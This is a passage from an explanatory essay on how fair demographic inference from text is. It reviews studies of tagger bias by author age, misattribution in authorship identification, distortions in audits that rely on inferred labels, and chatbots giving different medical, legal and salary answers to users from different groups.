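The tools that compute the features may also work less well for some writers. In *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) tested software that labels parts of speech, the kind the 2011 age model used for its grammar features. Developers usually train such software on newspaper articles, in this case from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1989 and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of the early 1990s, whose average readers are 55 and 47 years old. Hovy and Søgaard tested two programs on British and German customer reviews by people whose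 age, gender and region they knew, after labelling 600 sentences per language by hand.

| Reviewers | English: words labelled correctly | German: words labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Over 45 | 88.3% | 88.2% |

Both programs did better on the older reviewers in both languages, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. The gap was tiny in English, but in German the programs made about 13 percent more errors on the younger group.

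The difference between younger and older reviewers was partly in grammar. Older reviewers used more constructions built around nouns, as newspapers do, and younger ones used more built around verbs. Young Germans also tended to drop the pronoun at the start of a sentence, as in "Kann mich nicht beschweren" ("Can't complain"). This puts the verb first, where the software often mislabeled it as a noun. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the difference, because younger reviewers used words that were new to the software no more often than older ones did.

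Hovy and Søgaard did not test how this affects age prediction, and it could make the predictions more or less accurate. If the software makes the same mistake with most young writers, the mistake is a sign of youth, and a regression can learn a weight for it. The risk is greater for writers whose sentences the software gets wrong for some other reason, such as a 50-year-old who is still learning German. The damage is probably limited, because the 2011 model was almost as accurate with single words alone.

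Spelling can also mislead a model. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) reports that a commercial profiling program rated the users in a collection of online hate speech as somewhat less educated than average. The researchers suspected that the program was reacting to spelling mistakes by non-native speakers or by people who didn't care about spelling. In English, omitting the apostrophe in "don't" is a sign of youth, so an age model might underestimate the age of adults who are learning English or have dyslexia, though nobody seems to have tested this.

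### Few direct measurements

There is very little published evidence on whether age prediction from text is less accurate for speakers of particular dialects, ethnic minorities, disabled people or people writing in a second language. Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories found large errors for women, Nigerians, Pakistanis and older users, but only the errors for older users were about age, and the rest were about gender and country.

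*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of age predictions for men and women. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the usernames of 1,384 Twitter users who had reported their age and gender in a survey, and let the models look up the accounts. Neither model was notably better at predicting men's ages than women's. Both were less accurate for women on a separate set of 27 artificial accounts, but with so few accounts this may be due to chance.

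The result for real users is only weak evidence that text-based prediction is fair. The models also had access to names and profile pictures, and they made predictions even for suspended accounts, where little else was visible. The predictions were also limited to four age groups, one of which covered everyone from 25 to 64. The median age in the original survey was 33, so most users were probably in that group. A model could have overestimated the age of every woman in it by ten years without losing much accuracy, because only those 55 or older would have been placed in the wrong group.

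Related tasks give reason for caution. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites evidence that programs for detecting AI-written text systematically misclassify English texts by non-native speakers but classify native speakers' texts correctly. It also points out that researchers look for unfairness between groups of people and neglect the conditions in which a text was written. People in any group may have to write in a formal style. For example, most language models attributed a 17-year-old's exam answer to an adult, and comparing men with women would never reveal that kind of error.

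Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied authorship identification on Reddit, grouping users by the gender, native language or birth year they displayed next to their names. Their program picked which of 4, 8 or 16 people had written a comment. Its accuracy was about the same whatever the mix of people, and it was no more likely to misattribute comments by one group than by another. But when the researchers removed the true author from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the program tended to pick someone from the author's own group.

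This matters for the earlier example of a manager looking for the author of an anonymous complaint. If a young woman wrote it but isn't on the manager's list of suspects, another young woman is more likely to be blamed. A program may therefore be unfair when the true author isn't on the list, even if it looks fair when the author is. The study used comments of at least 128 words, and most of the non-native speakers reported a high level of English, so beginners may fare worse.

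### People who don't fit the categories

A model can only predict the categories in its training data. If these are "male" and "female", it misclassifies every non-binary person. This barely affects its overall accuracy when few users are non-binary. If 1 percent are, the model can be right 99 percent of the time and still misclassify all of them. *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) objects that the usual methods also assign each person a single racial or ethnic category and cannot capture how people's identities shift between situations.

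More detailed labels also cause problems. Wyss and Overdorf sorted users into "woman", "man" and "trans*" based on how they described themselves. They could not tell whether a label referred to sex or gender, and they dropped users who fitted more than one label. Those users might have been the hardest to classify.

The Dutch guessing game by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that two categories are too few even to describe how men and women write. The researchers placed each Twitter user on a scale according to the share of players who guessed "male". Men and women overlapped considerably on this scale, whereas they would have formed two separate clusters if everyone wrote in a typically male or typically female way. Of the players who saw tweets by one 15-year-old girl, 96 percent guessed that she was female, compared with only 46 percent for a 40-year-old woman who tweeted about politics.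 In general, players found it harder to identify older women as women. The researchers also warn against collecting data from groups that display their gender strongly, such as followers of sorority accounts, because a model that is accurate for them may be less accurate for everyone else.

Names are a common alternative to text for inferring gender or race, but this method inherently makes more errors for some groups than for others. If 90 percent of the people with a certain first name are women, a program that labels all of them female is right 90 percent of the time, and it mislabels only men and non-binary people. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used a 90 percent rule to choose names for testing chatbots. They could not find names that indicate a non-binary person, so they used names shared by men and women and called that group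 "unisex".

### Why some audits need inferred demographics

The best argument for inferring demographics despite these criticisms is that discrimination is hard to detect without them. An employer that wants to know whether its software rejects too many older applicants has to know who is older, and many applicants won't give their age. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* similarly argues that knowing who is in a research sample helps keep existing inequalities from getting worse.

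Errors in inferred ages distort an audit that uses them to check hiring software for age bias. Suppose half of the applicants are older and half younger, and a program infers the right group for 80 percent of each. The hiring software rejects 30 percent of the older applicants and 10 percent of the younger ones. Among applicants whom the program labels older, the rejection rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent, and among those it labels younger it is 14 percent. The audit therefore finds a gap of 12 percentage points when the real gap is 20.

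An audit can also overstate the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants if it relies on the same words as the hiring software. Suppose the software rejects 30 percent of applicants who sound older and 10 percent of those who sound younger, whatever their real age. An audit that infers age from the same cover letters finds a gap of 20 points, but the gap by real age is 12. An auditor cannot tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small without knowing some applicants' true ages.

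Labels from a source other than the text under test avoid this circularity. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020) describes a data set for testing whether hate speech detectors are fair. The researchers inferred demographic labels from users' profiles, including photos and locations, and released the labels but withheld the photos and user IDs. The labels still contain errors, but these don't come from the text under test.

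Audits can also intrude on people's privacy. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), researchers inferred users' gender and race from their posts and warned that errors in these labels could confound the results. To check, they repeated the analysis with labels based on names, but only for users they could de-anonymise. De-anonymising people to improve an audit is a serious intrusion when the research is about depression.

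### Different answers without a stated prediction

A chatbot's answers may differ between groups even if nobody asks it to predict anything about the user. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They added each of about 500 questions to the end of each conversation, as if the user had gone on to ask it. The questions were the same for every user and called for either a yes or no or a salary in dollars. One was whether to see a doctor about a headache that had lasted two days.

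The researchers designed the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who asked, and a doctor checked the medical ones. They used two open models, Llama3 (70 billion weights) and Qwen3 (32 billion). The table shows the main differences, measured against White users, men and 18- to 24-year-olds. Where the table names no model, the paper reports the pattern for the models in general.

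| Topic | Differences in the answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Most non-White groups were more likely to get advice to seek care, and people of mixed ethnicity less likely. Older users were less likely to get it, as were non-binary users with Qwen3. |
| Law | Llama3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers and people of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. |
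| Politics | Women, non-binary and Hispanic users got more liberal answers to factual questions. Black and older users got more conservative ones. |
| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible. |
| Salaries | Non-White and older users got lower recommendations. Women got higher ones from Llama3, and non-binary users from Qwen3. |

These differences are averages over all the questions on a topic. The researchers also calculated the share of individual questions that showed a statistically significant difference between two groups. This share exceeded 50 percent on some topics between Black and White users, and between women and men. It was about 10 to 20 percent between non-binary users and men, which is weaker evidence of a difference because around 5 percent of questions would pass this test by chance.

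Many of the differences were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of each answer, so a rise from 60 to 62 percent for "yes" could count as a difference even though most users would see the same reply. For medicine and law, they also picked the versions of the questions for which the models' answers were least certain, and these are presumably the easiest to sway. Some users may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, so the differences may not all come from subtle cues.

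### Does the model infer the group?

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment in 2026 with three other models and a second, larger set of conversations, and recorded the answers that users would see. They again found significant differences between groups, but the two groups furthest apart received different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions. The largest gap in recommended salary between groups was $571, while recommendations varied by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

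The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers much better than the user's demographics did. Salary recommendations were higher for people who had asked about luxury travel and lower for people who had asked about job hunting. With Gemma, the recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't. For two users who had discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,494 and $1,508.

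However, topics are not evenly spread across groups. Younger people asked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations in this study. (In the study by Kearney and colleagues, which used different models, older people got lower recommendations.) A chatbot can therefore disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it, just as a regression can underestimate a teacher's age because she writes about school. But topic explains only part of the differences, since including it in the analysis reduced the influence of demographics by a median of about 14 percent.

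How a model learns a user's identity also affects its answers. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put similar questions to three models and indicated that the user was Black or White through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. They measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, but at only 0.66 within the same group when the kind of cue differed. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users.

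Weeber and colleagues found the same inconsistency for age. When they told models that a user was older, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher and were over 10 percentage points more likely to advise seeing a doctor. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite on both questions when only the user's writing indicated age. Of 24 combinations of task and attribute, 20 showed significant differences when the user's message stated the attribute, compared with 9 when the model had only a real person's earlier conversation. A company that tests its chatbot only with explicitly stated attributes may therefore detect biases that most users never encounter while missing some that affect them.

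Explicit labels do matter when a company infers a user's age or gender and uses it to write messages to them. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked three models to write short messages about energy and climate policy for particular groups. Messages for men and young people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people stressed warmth and care. Adding a theme and a region to the prompt, as a real campaign would, widened the differences. A 60-year-old would therefore get a message shaped by an age stereotype whether a program predicted her age correctly or took her for 30.

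### What each remedy costs

**Balanced training data.** Hovy and Søgaard think that choosing training data with demographics in mind could fix most of the bias they found. This requires collecting texts along with sensitive details about their writers. Copying the few texts already available is easier but works less well, because the copies contain no new words. Hong and colleagues duplicated data from older age groups before training their age models, and their classifier's precision and recall still fell drastically for those groups. If older and younger adults write alike, even balancing the data with new texts mostly moves error from one group to the other.

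A group-specific correction, such as adding four years for group B, can remove an error that always goes in the same direction. The service first has to ask who belongs to the group or infer it. If it mistook the 20-year-old in group A for a member of group B, her predicted age would rise from 24 to 28. The 2011 model's weight for men is a correction of this kind, and it has no correct value for a non-binary writer. Some people will also object in principle to giving two writers of the same text different predicted ages.

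A program can decline to answer unless it is confident. The depression study kept only users for whom its classifier was more than 95 percent confident about their demographic group. These users probably write most typically for their group, so the results may not hold for the rest. Abstaining also requires a useful measure of confidence, and Lee found that the confidence stated by five of six leading language models did not indicate whether they were right. An age gate also needs a rule for people the program declines to classify. If the service asks them for ID, and the program abstains for 10 percent of native speakers and 30 percent of non-native speakers, non-native speakers have to show ID three times as often.

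An easy appeal helps people whatever the cause of the error, and the service doesn't need to know their group. But the people the model misjudges have to prove their age. For example, an adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode has to supply a selfie or an ID. If a model makes more mistakes about one group, people in that group spend more time on appeals and hand over more documents.

People can also appeal only the decisions they can see. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request gets one number and cannot know what number someone else would have been given. The company has to look for such differences itself, and it may not be able to remove the ones it finds. When Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, the instruction worked only for the political questions.
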